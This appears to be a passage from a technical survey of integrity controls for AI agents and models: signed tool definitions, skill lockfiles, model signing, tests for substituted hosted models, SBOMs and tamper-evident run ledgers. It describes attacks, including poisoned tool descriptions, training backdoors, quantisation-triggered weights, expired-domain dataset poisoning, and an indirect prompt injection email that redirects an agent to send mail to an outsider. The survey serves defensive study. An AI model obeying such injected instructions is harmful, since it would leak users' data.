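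Other designs differ mainly in how they handle keys. Assay's *SPEC Tool Signing v1* puts a signature inside the tool definition, and its sample also includes the public key for checking it. An attacker could replace that key with their own, so the client must already know which keys to accept. Assay's *ADR 011 Tool Signing* applies Sigstore's short-lived keys to tool definitions, so nobody has to guard a key for years, but users still have to know which developer's identity to expect.

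*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing the whole tool definition and every message. The scheme has levels from L0, with no verification, to L4, where both sides prove their identity and check for revoked credentials. Software that doesn't support the scheme keeps working, which makes adoption easier but leaves users of that software with no new protection. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that the Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted as a standard.

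A host can also pin a publisher's key instead of one release's digest. It then accepts every later release the publisher signs, including one with a compromised dependency. This saves the user from approving each update but gives up the main benefit of a pin.

The phrase "signed manifest" can also refer to a signed request to call a tool. In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) sign each request but leave the tool's definition unsigned. The operator holds the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. When a model asks to analyse a transaction log, for example, the system records the tool, the access it needs and the time. It checks this record against the operator's policy, signs it, verifies the signature and adds the record to a log before the call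 goes ahead.

This would not detect a change to the definition or to the program behind it. It could still limit the damage, since a policy that forbids reading credential files would block the call prompted by the poisoned list_dir description. Jamshidi and colleagues exclude insiders and a fully compromised agent runtime from their threat model.

Their tests used up to 50,000 synthetic requests. The system rejected more than 98.7% of the invalid ones, and verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds. The timing suggests that the checks are fast enough to be practical. The rejection rate is harder to interpret, because an exact check for an expired date or a bad signature should reject every request that has one. The paper's list of settings also contains unfilled placeholders for the signature scheme and the number of runs, so nobody could repeat the experiment from it.

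In *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a host admits a whole server if it presents a valid clearance statement, and a list for each server limits which tools the agent may call. The system runs in production. The paper leaves clearance for individual tools and a way to revoke statements to future work, so a server that becomes malicious after admission could keep its clearance.

### Lockfiles for servers and skills

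Some tools already write lockfiles for MCP. cc_audit's *pinning.rs* saves pins for server configurations in .cc-audit-pins.json, and MCPShield, which Bhardwaj describes, stores SHA-512 digests in mcp.lock.json. A digest of a configuration detects a change to the command or address the host uses, but not a change behind that address, so the lockfile should also include the tool definitions.

Skills are easier to lock because the operator has the files and can record a digest for each one in a lockfile. The operator needs to keep the lockfile where the skill's scripts cannot write to it, or a script could change the skill and then update the digest to match.

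SkillFortify (Bhardwaj, March 2026) produces a lockfile in which each entry records a trust score and the result of an automated analysis of the skill, as well as a digest. It treats skills and their dependencies as a graph and uses a solver to find versions that satisfy every version range and security limit. The same inputs always produce the same lockfile. The solver takes a median of 27 milliseconds for a graph of 1,000 components, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

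The trust levels, which Bhardwaj adapted from an older version of SLSA, run from L1 for basic provenance to L4 for formal verification. SkillFortify's score draws on a skill's provenance, behaviour, community and history. Scores multiply along a chain of dependencies, so a skill that would score 0.9 alone drops to 0.72 if it relies on a component that scores 0.8. They also decay when nobody maintains the skill. Bhardwaj proves that more favourable evidence never lowers a score. This is reasonable when the evidence is honest, but an attacker who can fake favourable evidence can also keep adding it without lowering the score.

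The paper also proves that a skill which passes the analysis cannot use resources beyond those it declares, within the paper's model of how skills run. A skill could still do harm with the resources it declares. For example, one with permission to read files and use the network could send those files to a stranger. It also seems hard to extend such a proof to written instructions, because their effect depends on the language model that reads them.

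In a test on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms and had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.15%. Those figures imply that it missed 20 of the malicious skills. Bhardwaj also reports that the more elaborate part of the analysis, which tracks how information flows through a skill, caught nothing in this set that simple pattern matching had missed.

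SkillFortify's lockfile has fields for attestations, but Bhardwaj leaves signing to a later version, so no key protects the entries yet. A marketplace could fill part of this gap by signing its catalogue with its own key, much as the npm registry signs its packages. Users could then detect whether a mirror had swapped a skill's files. The signature would not cover what the skill does or the outside pages it tells the agent to read. If the marketplace accepts uploads without the author's signature, as OpenClaw's does, the marketplace's signature would not show that the author made the upload either. The installer would also have to enforce the catalogue's pins, which installers have not always done.

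### What a design can establish

A close reading can reveal an attack that a design will miss, even if nobody runs it. Two examples are the lower version number in ETDI's sample code and the outside document that no digest covers. A working implementation can also show how much time the design takes and that its parts work together. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* describes a system in production, which is good evidence that operators can run it but little evidence that it stops attackers.

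Most of these designs rely on a person to read an approval prompt, and a design paper cannot show how carefully people will read it. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that repeated approvals have to remain usable, but they did not test their design on users. The number of reviews depends on how often tool definitions change. An operator with 200 pinned tools, each changing once every three months, would review about two definitions a day and could probably keep up. If each tool changed every week, she would face nearly 30 a day and might soon approve them without reading.

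## Designs and tests for model weights and hosted models

An operator who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can check the files once and keep them for years, unlike a remote tool's definitions, which can keep changing in small ways. If a company hosts the model, the operator never has the files and has to judge the model by its answers or by evidence from the company.

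### Signing a downloaded model

A downloaded model is a folder that usually holds a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template as well as the weights. The tokenizer turns text into the numbers the weights take as input. The chat template wraps each message in markers that separate the user's words from the operator's instructions, so someone who edits it can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights. Some folders also contain code, and Google warns that attackers can exploit some model file formats to run their own code. A signature that covers only the weights would not detect changes to the other files.

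Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers the whole folder.

1. The publisher's software computes a digest of every file.
2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, computes the digests again and compares them with the manifest.

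NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, a user checks a model by downloading it, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then running one command. All three come from NGC, so an attacker who controlled the catalogue could replace them together, although a user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

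A signature protects a model only against changes made after signing. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out that nothing on a public model hub shows whether an uploaded model matches the one that came out of training. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends signing within the training job and recording the signature in a public log, so that an insider can't quietly release a model in the company's name. OpenSSF describes a prototype on Google's hub, Kaggle, that signs models automatically during upload. Signing at upload is easier for model authors, but the hub would also sign a model that someone had altered between training and upload.

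It is unclear how many published models are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face, one of the most popular hubs, before OMS existed, and nobody seems to have published a newer figure. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and leaked secrets, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), but a clean scan doesn't show who made the model.

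### Revisions, adapters and quantised copies

An operator can pin a model even if nobody has signed it. Hugging Face keeps each model in a git repository, so each revision, or saved state, has a commit identifier like those used to pin plugins. A program that loads a model by name alone gets the latest revision, which the publisher can change at any time. If the program also specifies a revision's full identifier, it gets the same files every time, unless the publisher deletes them. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves, needs its own pin in addition to the base model's.

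Many people run a quantised copy of a model, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the individuals and small groups who make and adapt such copies now considerably influence what ordinary users can run. The original publisher's signature does not cover a quantised copy, because quantising changes the bytes. The copy's maker can sign it, but that signature doesn't link the copy to the original weights. To confirm the link, a user would have to quantise the signed original weights and compare the result's digest with the copy's, as with a reproducible build.

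Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often publishers provide enough information to repeat a model's quantisation. They examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, and found usable files in 198. None of the 198 provided everything needed. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148, but no repository fully described the compiler settings and type of processor.

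GGUF has no field for those settings. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories with unusually good records, and the published information was enough to reproduce one. When they added the few missing details, which were the exact number format for each part of the model and the right setting for a compiler shortcut that merges a multiplication with an addition, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an x86 processor. Turning the shortcut off also made the results agree across the two types of processor they tested, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked.

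The publisher has to supply one input, a file of statistics that guides how the weights are rounded and is computed by running the model on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed this file from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new version changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Publishers should therefore release the file and its digest with the model.

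Rebuilding a quantised copy doesn't protect against an attack hidden in the original weights. An attacker can design weights that behave well at full precision but badly once quantised, so quantising them without tampering still produces a harmful copy. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research in which this kind of attack succeeded 88.7% of the time.

### Backdoors and repeatable training

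A model can also learn a backdoor in training, which is hidden behaviour activated by a trigger such as a particular phrase. Sharif cites a finding that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough, whatever the size of the model. The publisher may not know about the poisoned documents, and the model's signature is still valid because nobody altered the weights after training. Google explicitly assumes in its case for signing that the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

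For a model, the equivalent of a reproducible build would be to repeat the training from the same code and data and get identical weights. Rounding usually prevents this. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into pieces, and different GPUs split them differently. Changing the number of machines can also change the order of the training data. Hatta's *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that even a release with all 17 components in the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework does not guarantee identical weights.

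Companies can repeat a training run on their own machines and get the same weights. *DASH* (2026) describes this practice as increasingly standard in industry, although it can lower training throughput by up to 37.9%. Repeating a run helps developers find faults, but an outsider with different hardware could still get different weights.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) overcame this problem for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every sum, the order of the data and the way the software draws random numbers, so that processors from different makers give identical results. They also published the training data, copies of the model saved every 100 steps, and a digest for every step. An auditor can replay one step on a single machine and compare digests. The full run took about a month on 48 GPUs, which is too much for any single auditor to replay,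 so the plan is for many people to check different steps.

This works only if auditors check nearly the whole training run. The model trained on 400 billion tokens (word fragments) at about 4.7 million per step, or roughly 85,000 steps. If one step had been altered, an auditor who checked 1,000 at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding it. Reproducible training also cost about five times as much as conventional training, and the library that makes the results match is proprietary. A complete audit would expose training on undisclosed data but would not flag poisoned documents in the published data, though people could search for them there.

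Signing a statement about the training takes less work for a developer. Sharif's draft links signed records of the training data, the weights, any quantised copy, the deployed model and each answer. The first record contains one digest that covers every training document, so the developer can't later swap a document unnoticed. But the record doesn't prove that the weights came from those documents. The sample record also lists zero suspicious documents found, and a reader has to trust the developer on that count. The draft is one person's proposal, and its expiry date was 2 October 2026.

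### Getting the same answer twice

A model with pinned weights can give different answers to the same question even when the operator turns off random sampling. Thinking Machines Lab traced these differences mainly to how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the GPU groups its sums. This slightly changes the rounding, which occasionally changes a word and then everything after it.

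*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the server's load altered 33 of 1,319 answers to a set of school mathematics problems. The deterministic modes built into two common serving programs prevent this, but took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Detent, which keeps the faster calculations and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports minimal slowdown from calculations that don't depend on the batch.

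An operator who runs her own model can save some requests with their answers and later check that the same requests still produce exactly the same text. For this check to work, she also has to pin the hardware and software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work between GPUs all stayed the same. The hardware requirement may eventually become less strict, since *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results for one major type of calculation on three generations of GPU.

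### The names of hosted models

A hosted model's name may include a date that identifies one version, as in gpt-4-turbo-2026-03-31, a sample name in Sharif's draft. A name without a date, such as gpt-4-turbo, is often an alias that the provider can move to a newer version at any time.

An operator should use a hosted model's dated name if there is one. This protects her from planned upgrades, but the provider can still change what it runs under that name.

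Resellers may also serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to well-known models and found widespread substitution. Answers from one service's "GPT-5" matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

### Testing which model an API serves

A user can compare a hosted model's answers with those of the model she expects. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this and applies it to Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and many companies host. The user collects answers from the published weights and from the hosting company's API, and the test estimates whether both sets could have come from the same model.

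Their main simulations used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source. For any two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. It combines these counts into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = (average matches between two reference answers) + (average matches between two API answers) − 2 × (average matches between one of each)

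Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two API answers. If both sources run the same model, a reference answer and an API answer should also match at about 12 positions, which gives a distance of about 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. Chance can also produce a small distance, so the user can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones.

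At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model that had been quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in its word choices). It was much less likely to detect a mild reduction in precision to 16 bits.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models. They flagged 11, including all of Perplexity's, because the answers differed from those of Meta's weights. No single test cost more than a dollar. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. The test doesn't show why answers differ, and an honest mistake in the provider's software could be the cause. The paper discloses that its coauthor Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

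*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results. For smaller quantised models, the chance of detection stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. Differences between providers' serving software could also cause false alarms. A dishonest provider could make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Before relying on the test, a user should try it on a copy she has quantised herself, to see whether it detects the change she is worried about.

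*DiFR* (2025) describes another option, the rank-based uniformity test. The test takes one API answer per prompt, typically compares it with 100 from a local copy of the model, and checks whether the API's word choices are as likely as they should be. It uses fewer API requests but still requires the weights.

Users of closed models such as GPT and Claude have no weights to compare, but they can compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones, which is another form of trust on first use. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints from 10 providers over more than four months. The checks compared the probabilities that each model gave to possible next tokens, and they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints (about 15%). Outsiders could not confirm these changes. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to share details, though Nebius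 said it makes changes regularly.

For APIs that return only text, without probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes looking for prompts at which the model is almost evenly split between possible next tokens, because even a small change to the model can change which token is most likely. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest that needs only text, and its developers have run it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

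*AgentProv* (2026) applies the maximum mean discrepancy to the tools a model chooses. An agent's operator probably cares more about those choices than about Wikipedia passages. Testing with prompts that resemble the operator's ordinary requests may also be safer, because a dishonest provider could recognise a standard test and answer it with the genuine model.

### Evidence from the provider's hardware

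A provider that wants to prove which model it runs can use a trusted execution environment, a protected region of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the hardware signs a statement containing a measurement of the program inside, and the user compares that measurement with the value she expects. The statement can also include a random number she has just sent, so the provider can't reuse an old statement.

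The measurement covers the server program but not the weights, so the program has to measure them. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the server's code is public and the weights are secret. The server computes a digest of the weights it loads and adds it to the signed evidence. The user can trust this digest because she can read the server's code and confirm that the same code is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) measures the base model and its adapter once at startup rather than for every request.

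This would let the user pin the digest of a model she never holds. She could then detect any change to the weights, even if the provider kept the model's name. *Attestable Audit* adds a certificate that ties the digest to test results, such as a score for resisting malicious instructions hidden in text.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that this approach makes users rely on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The alternatives have larger problems. A signed receipt for each answer, as in Sharif's draft, comes from the same company the user wants to check. Repeating the calculation requires the weights. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a provider did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights, but the most efficient existing system takes around 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to process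 the prompt.

For now, hardware evidence is probably the most practical choice for a provider willing to offer it. As with a remote server, the user can't keep an old version running, so when the provider retires the weights she pinned, she will have to test the new ones or go elsewhere.

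## Standards for bills of materials, and records of a run

An operator can use a software bill of materials (SBOM) to find which of her systems contain a flawed component. Standards bodies have been extending SBOMs to AI since 2023, but these lists suit downloaded models better than remote tools.

### Are we affected?

CISA expects an SBOM to list each component's name, version, producer, licence and digest, and at least one identifier for looking it up in other databases. It should also show which components depend on which, who wrote the SBOM, and when it was last changed.

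Suppose researchers announce a flaw in version 2.4.1 of the date library. A hospital with SBOMs for 400 programs searches them for the library and finds it in 12. The makers of those 12 can publish a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement on whether the flaw affects their program, since a program may include the library without using the faulty part.

The hospital can also ignore the other 388 programs. CISA intends SBOMs to support this conclusion, but the conclusion is safe only if the lists are complete. The 2021 guidance asked only for top-level dependencies. The 2026 edition covers indirect dependencies at any depth and tells authors to state whether a missing detail is unknown or withheld.

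### Entries for models and datasets

The two widely used formats are CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX has covered AI since version 1.5, released in June 2023. The entry below is based on the sample in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, with a shortened digest added and most descriptive fields left out.

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
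  "publisher": "Example Inc.",
  "name": "text-to-speech-model",
  "version": "2.0",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..."}],
  "pedigree": {"ancestors": [
    {"type": "machine-learning-model",
     "name": "base-phoneme-model", "version": "0.9.0"}]},
  "modelCard": {"modelParameters": {
    "task": "text-to-speech",
    "datasets": [{"ref": "component-t2s-training-data"}]}}
}
```

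In CycloneDX, the "ancestors" field names the model that a given model came from, and "datasets" points to a separate entry for the training data. The CycloneDX sample has no digest for either the model or the dataset. It identifies the dataset by a web address and the version "SNAPSHOT", so a reader couldn't tell whether somebody had replaced the data.

SPDX divides its fields into profiles. SPDX's *AI* defines a profile for AI systems and models, and a separate dataset profile covers datasets' sources, processing, quality and licensing. The build profile holds a build's settings and a digest of its configuration, much like a provenance record.

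Sharif objects that both formats describe a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. A signature on the whole SBOM would show only who wrote it.

### Official guidance on AI

Official guidance began with BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a concept paper by Germany's cybersecurity agency and its G7 partners. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed it with a voluntary list of minimum elements. These cover the SBOM itself, the AI system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. CISA's guidance of July 2026 refers readers to this list and adds no AI elements of its own.

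The G7 list works well for a downloaded model, whose entry includes a digest, the training methods and the models it was derived from. For a hosted model, the digest will usually be unknown. Remote tools have no entry of their own, and external services' APIs appear only as an example of what to describe under the system's data flow.

The G7 group also considered an element for how much an AI system decides by itself, which could help an operator estimate the damage from a compromise. It left the element out, noting that countries may handle the matter differently, for example through safety requirements.

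### An entry for a remote tool

CycloneDX has a separate kind of entry for services, meaning external APIs that a program may call. A remote MCP server that searches support tickets could have this entry:

```json
{
  "provider": {"name": "Example Tickets"},
  "name": "tickets-mcp",
  "version": "1.4",
  "endpoints": ["https://tickets.example/mcp"],
  "authenticated": true,
  "x-trust-boundary": true,
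  "data": [{"flow": "bi-directional", "classification": "customer data"}],
  "properties": [
    {"name": "example:toolDefinitionsSha256", "value": "a41f..."}]
}
```

| What an investigator would want to know | Field in a service entry |
|---|---|
| Who runs the server, and where | provider, endpoints |
| Its version | version, as the provider reports it |
| Whether it requires a login | authenticated |
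| Whether data leaves the organisation | x-trust-boundary, data |
| The tool definitions the agent received | None, so the sample uses a free property |
| The program behind the tools | None, and the operator has no copy to hash |
| When an agent used it | None |

Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* provides free-form properties for data that it doesn't officially support. Two BOM authors could give the same digest different names, so ordinary SBOM software wouldn't compare them. MetaCPAN's documentation of a CycloneDX library lists a signature field for services, but no digest field.

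OWASP's unfinished draft for agents, *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, has the same gap. Its sample finance agent has a web-search tool and a Python tool. The entry for the search tool lists its address, login method and time limit as free-form properties, but neither tool has a digest.

OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon* announces a larger change for autumn 2026. The new version separates an agent's declared behaviour, such as the tools it may call and when it needs human approval, from its observed behaviour, meaning what it did.

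### Why a list written before the run is incomplete

An SBOM written in advance for the agent that fixed the checkout page would have left out the web page the agent found during its run. Such gaps undermine the kind of conclusion the hospital drew about its other 388 programs. If that web page turns out to contain malicious instructions, searching the SBOMs won't reveal that the agent read it. A match in an agent's SBOM is also less informative, because it shows only that the agent could have used the component.

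Writing SBOMs more often helps only a little. CISA asks for a new SBOM with every release, but warns that cloud software changes so often that this could overwhelm producers and operators. An agent can also start using a new component in the middle of a task, when there is no release to prompt a new SBOM.

### Recording what the agent loaded

The host handles every tool call, so it can record each component as the agent loads it. Each record needs the run, the component, its provider and address, a digest of the file or definition, and the time. If the host also stores digests of the request and the result, an investigator can later confirm that saved copies of them are genuine.

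*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes a similar ledger for systems with several agents. Each record identifies the sender and receiver and includes the time, the model version, and digests of the input, the output and the agent's list of tools. It also includes a digest of the previous record, so if somebody edits record 40, its digest no longer matches the one stored in record 41. Both parties sign each record, so an agent can't later change the input it claims to have received. Zhou contrasts this with OpenTelemetry, the usual standard for tracing programs, where anyone with access to the storage can edit traces unnoticed.

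Deleting the newest records leaves the rest of the chain intact, so the operator should regularly send the latest digest to a third party. Zhou's design relies on whoever runs the ledger not to leave records out. It also needs a signature from the other party to the interaction, which ordinary MCP servers don't provide. If only the host signs, an attacker who controls it could write false records.

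Zhou's records take up about 250 bytes each, so a million calls would take up about 250 megabytes. The full inputs and outputs take up far more space and may contain private data, but without them an investigator would have only digests.

### Which runs called this server between Tuesday and Friday?

Suppose Example Tickets announces that an attacker controlled its server from 09:00 on Tuesday 1 December until 17:00 on Friday 4 December. The operator has these records:

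| Run | Time | Event at tickets.example | Digest of definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Monday 16:10 | Called search_tickets | a41f |
| 102 | Tuesday 11:25 | Called search_tickets | a41f |
| 103 | Wednesday 09:40 | Listed the tools, called none | c90e |
| 104 | Thursday 14:05 | Called search_tickets | c90e |
| 105 | Friday 18:30 | Called search_tickets | a41f |

She runs a query:

```sql
SELECT run, time, definitions_digest
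FROM records
WHERE server = 'tickets.example' AND event = 'call'
  AND time BETWEEN '2026-12-01 09:00' AND '2026-12-04 17:00';
```

It returns runs 102 and 104. The tool definitions had changed by run 104, so she starts there. She can't rule out run 102, because the attacker may have changed the program before the definitions. For both runs, she retrieves the saved results, checks them against their digests, and reads what the agent did next.

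The query misses run 103, in which the model read the altered definitions without calling the tool. A malicious description can affect how a model uses other tools even if the model never calls the tool it describes, so she should repeat the search without the condition on the event. Run 105 came after the attack, but it also needs checking if it used a file that run 104 wrote. An SBOM would have shown only that the agent could reach the server in all five runs.

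### Binding an agent to its tools

Zhou's March 2026 proposal also gives each agent a certificate, in an extended version of the format that websites use. The certificate names the agent's model and contains a digest of the agent's tool list, which records each tool's version, permissions and own digest. When the agent asks for access to something, a verifier checks that the certificate leads back to a trusted issuer, that the current tools match the digest, that the agent's permissions are sufficient, and that nobody has revoked the certificate. If the agent has gained or changed a tool, it loses access until a person or organisation authorises the new list.

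The digest covers the source code of open-source tools, but only the name, version and input format of closed ones. Zhou acknowledges that a remote provider can therefore change its program unnoticed.

The rule also conflicts with discovery at runtime. Zhou estimates that ten tools with weekly updates would require about 520 certificate operations a year, which a computer could handle easily but which would be a lot for a person to approve. The suggested remedies are certificates that cover a range of versions or renew automatically, but either would let in updates that nobody has read.

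### Checking a run by repeating it

An agent with a valid certificate could still secretly use a different model. To detect this, a verifier gives the declared model the recorded input and settings and compares the new output with the original. Zhou's main measure is the share of matching characters:

match = (positions with the same character) ÷ (length of the longer output)

An extra word at the start shifts everything after it, so two nearly identical answers can score close to zero.

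Zhou tested nine models from seven companies, running 100 prompts ten times each at a sampling temperature of zero. The paper reports 5,400 calls, although this design would need 9,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent, with an average match of 0.987 between its own answers. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.617 and Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.169. The average match between answers from different models was 0.114.

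The proposal handles this variation by letting each agent's certificate guarantee exact repetition, approximate repetition or neither. Approximate repetition requires a match score above 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose. The average score between prose from two different models is above 0.10, so a substitute model would often pass.

The best single threshold across all nine models was 0.146. Zhou's accuracy figures imply that, at this threshold, the share of genuine answers rejected and the share of substitutes' answers accepted add up to about 43%. Zhou estimates that about 2% of substitutes' answers pass. If so, about 41% of genuine answers fail, and a model of average consistency would have less than a 1% chance of passing ten checks in a row. The method therefore looks usable for very consistent models, but not for others unless their providers adopt the deterministic methods described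 earlier.

An agent with no guarantee of repeatability gets a lower trust level. Its position in a chain of agents also matters. For example, a research agent might pass notes to a summariser, which passes a summary to a writer. If nobody can repeat the summariser's work, repeating the writer's work shows only that the writer handled the summary faithfully. Zhou recommends putting less consistent models at the end of such a chain, or adding human review or hardware evidence after them.

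A verifier can save money by repeating only a random sample. Zhou proves that if all *n* checks pass, the verifier can be 99% confident that at most 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*) of the answers would fail. This limit is about 9% for 50 checks and 2.3% for 200. A backdoor that activates on one request in 1,000 is well below both limits, so these checks would not rule it out.

In a test with backdoors in three open models, the checks had a detection rate of at least 90% in every configuration. These backdoors were easy to detect because the altered models' answers had an average similarity of only 0.057 to the originals', lower than for two unrelated models. Zhou acknowledges that subtler methods may be harder to detect.

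The checks also can't detect that a hosting company has substituted a model if the verifier must use that company's API, because the company can run the substitute again. They don't reliably detect a malicious tool either. If the verifier reuses the tool's recorded result, the model reads the same malicious text and will probably respond the same way. If the verifier calls the tool again, the result may differ only because the data has changed.

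### Detection and prevention

Zhou also tested the whole system on a research assistant made of five Claude-based agents. The system detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. The checks and records added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds. That figure can't include repeating the model's work, which Zhou argues takes at least as much computation as doing it the first time.

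Checks of the certificate or the ledger detected six of the seven attacks. In the seventh, an agent with a valid certificate returned an attacker's text instead of its model's answer, and the verifier found this only by repeating the step after the run had finished. The threshold for that check was 0.85, but Claude Sonnet 4, the model on that agent's certificate, had averaged 0.823 against itself in the earlier test, so the model's real answers might often fail.

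A record made during a run does not prevent harm in that run. By Zhou's own classification, the system prevents six of twelve kinds of attack, all through checks on certificates and permissions. When a tool's result contains malicious instructions, the ledger only helps people trace them afterwards.

This is a good reason to require approval before an agent does anything irreversible, such as paying an invoice or sending a file outside the company. Records are still worth keeping, particularly for remote tools, where a pin can't cover the program. After a warning, the operator can use the records to find the affected runs, replace any passwords those runs exposed, and block the altered definition in future. But somebody has to notice the attack first. If Example Tickets had never announced the break-in, the only clue in the operator's records would have been the change from a41f to c90e,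 and there would have been no clue at all if the attacker had left the definitions alone.

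## Methods for content an agent retrieves

Records of a run show which web pages an agent read, but an operator can rarely approve those pages in advance. She doesn't know the addresses before the run, and an approved copy would often be out of date, because the agent needs current information such as flight times or details of a new software flaw. A page's digest also changes whether someone has rewritten the article or only replaced an advertisement.

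Unapproved text is dangerous because an agent's model reads the user's request and any retrieved content as one stretch of text, and may follow instructions in either. An instruction in retrieved content can therefore act much like untrusted code. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One email contains a line telling the agent to send the top message in her mailbox to an outside address instead. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

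### A precedent from image datasets

Before AI agents were common, researchers studied how the content at a fixed web address can change. In 2023 many datasets for training image models were lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright kept the maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves. Anyone who wanted the dataset had to download each picture from its original site, sometimes years after the maintainer collected the list.

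Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that some domain names of sites hosting pictures for training datasets had expired. An attacker could buy the names and serve different pictures at the same addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the pictures in any of the ten datasets examined. The researchers bought a few of the domains, served no pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

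The researchers also simulated the damage on their own machines. In a copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million pictures, they replaced 1,000 pictures from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. A model trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of attempts. They searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

The proposed fix was to publish a SHA-256 digest for every picture, so that downloading software could discard any that didn't match. This stops the attack completely, but it also discards pictures that somebody has resized or saved in another format. Carlini and colleagues had an original 2018 copy of one dataset, which contained 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests, so enforcing the digests would have discarded over 60% of those still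 online. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small visual changes, would keep more of the altered pictures, but attackers can design a harmful picture that passes it.

Six of the ten datasets now publish digests, and the most popular downloading program has an option to check them. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of the study have none. Publishing digests isn't enough, since nearly all the programs people used to download two older face datasets didn't check the digests published with them.

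A poisoned web page can influence an agent within seconds of loading, while a poisoned image has no effect until someone trains a model on it. If a skill sends the agent to an outside page for instructions, an attacker could also replace those instructions by buying the page's domain after it expires.

### Frozen copies

If an agent doesn't need current information, the operator can give it a frozen collection of documents and turn off live search. Researchers do this to make experiments repeatable. *FVA-RAG* (2025), which tests a way to reduce false answers from models, ran all 817 of its test questions against saved search results. It gives the size and SHA-256 digest of each results file, but not the files themselves, because they contain other people's text. A reader who obtained a copy elsewhere could use the digests to confirm that it was genuine.

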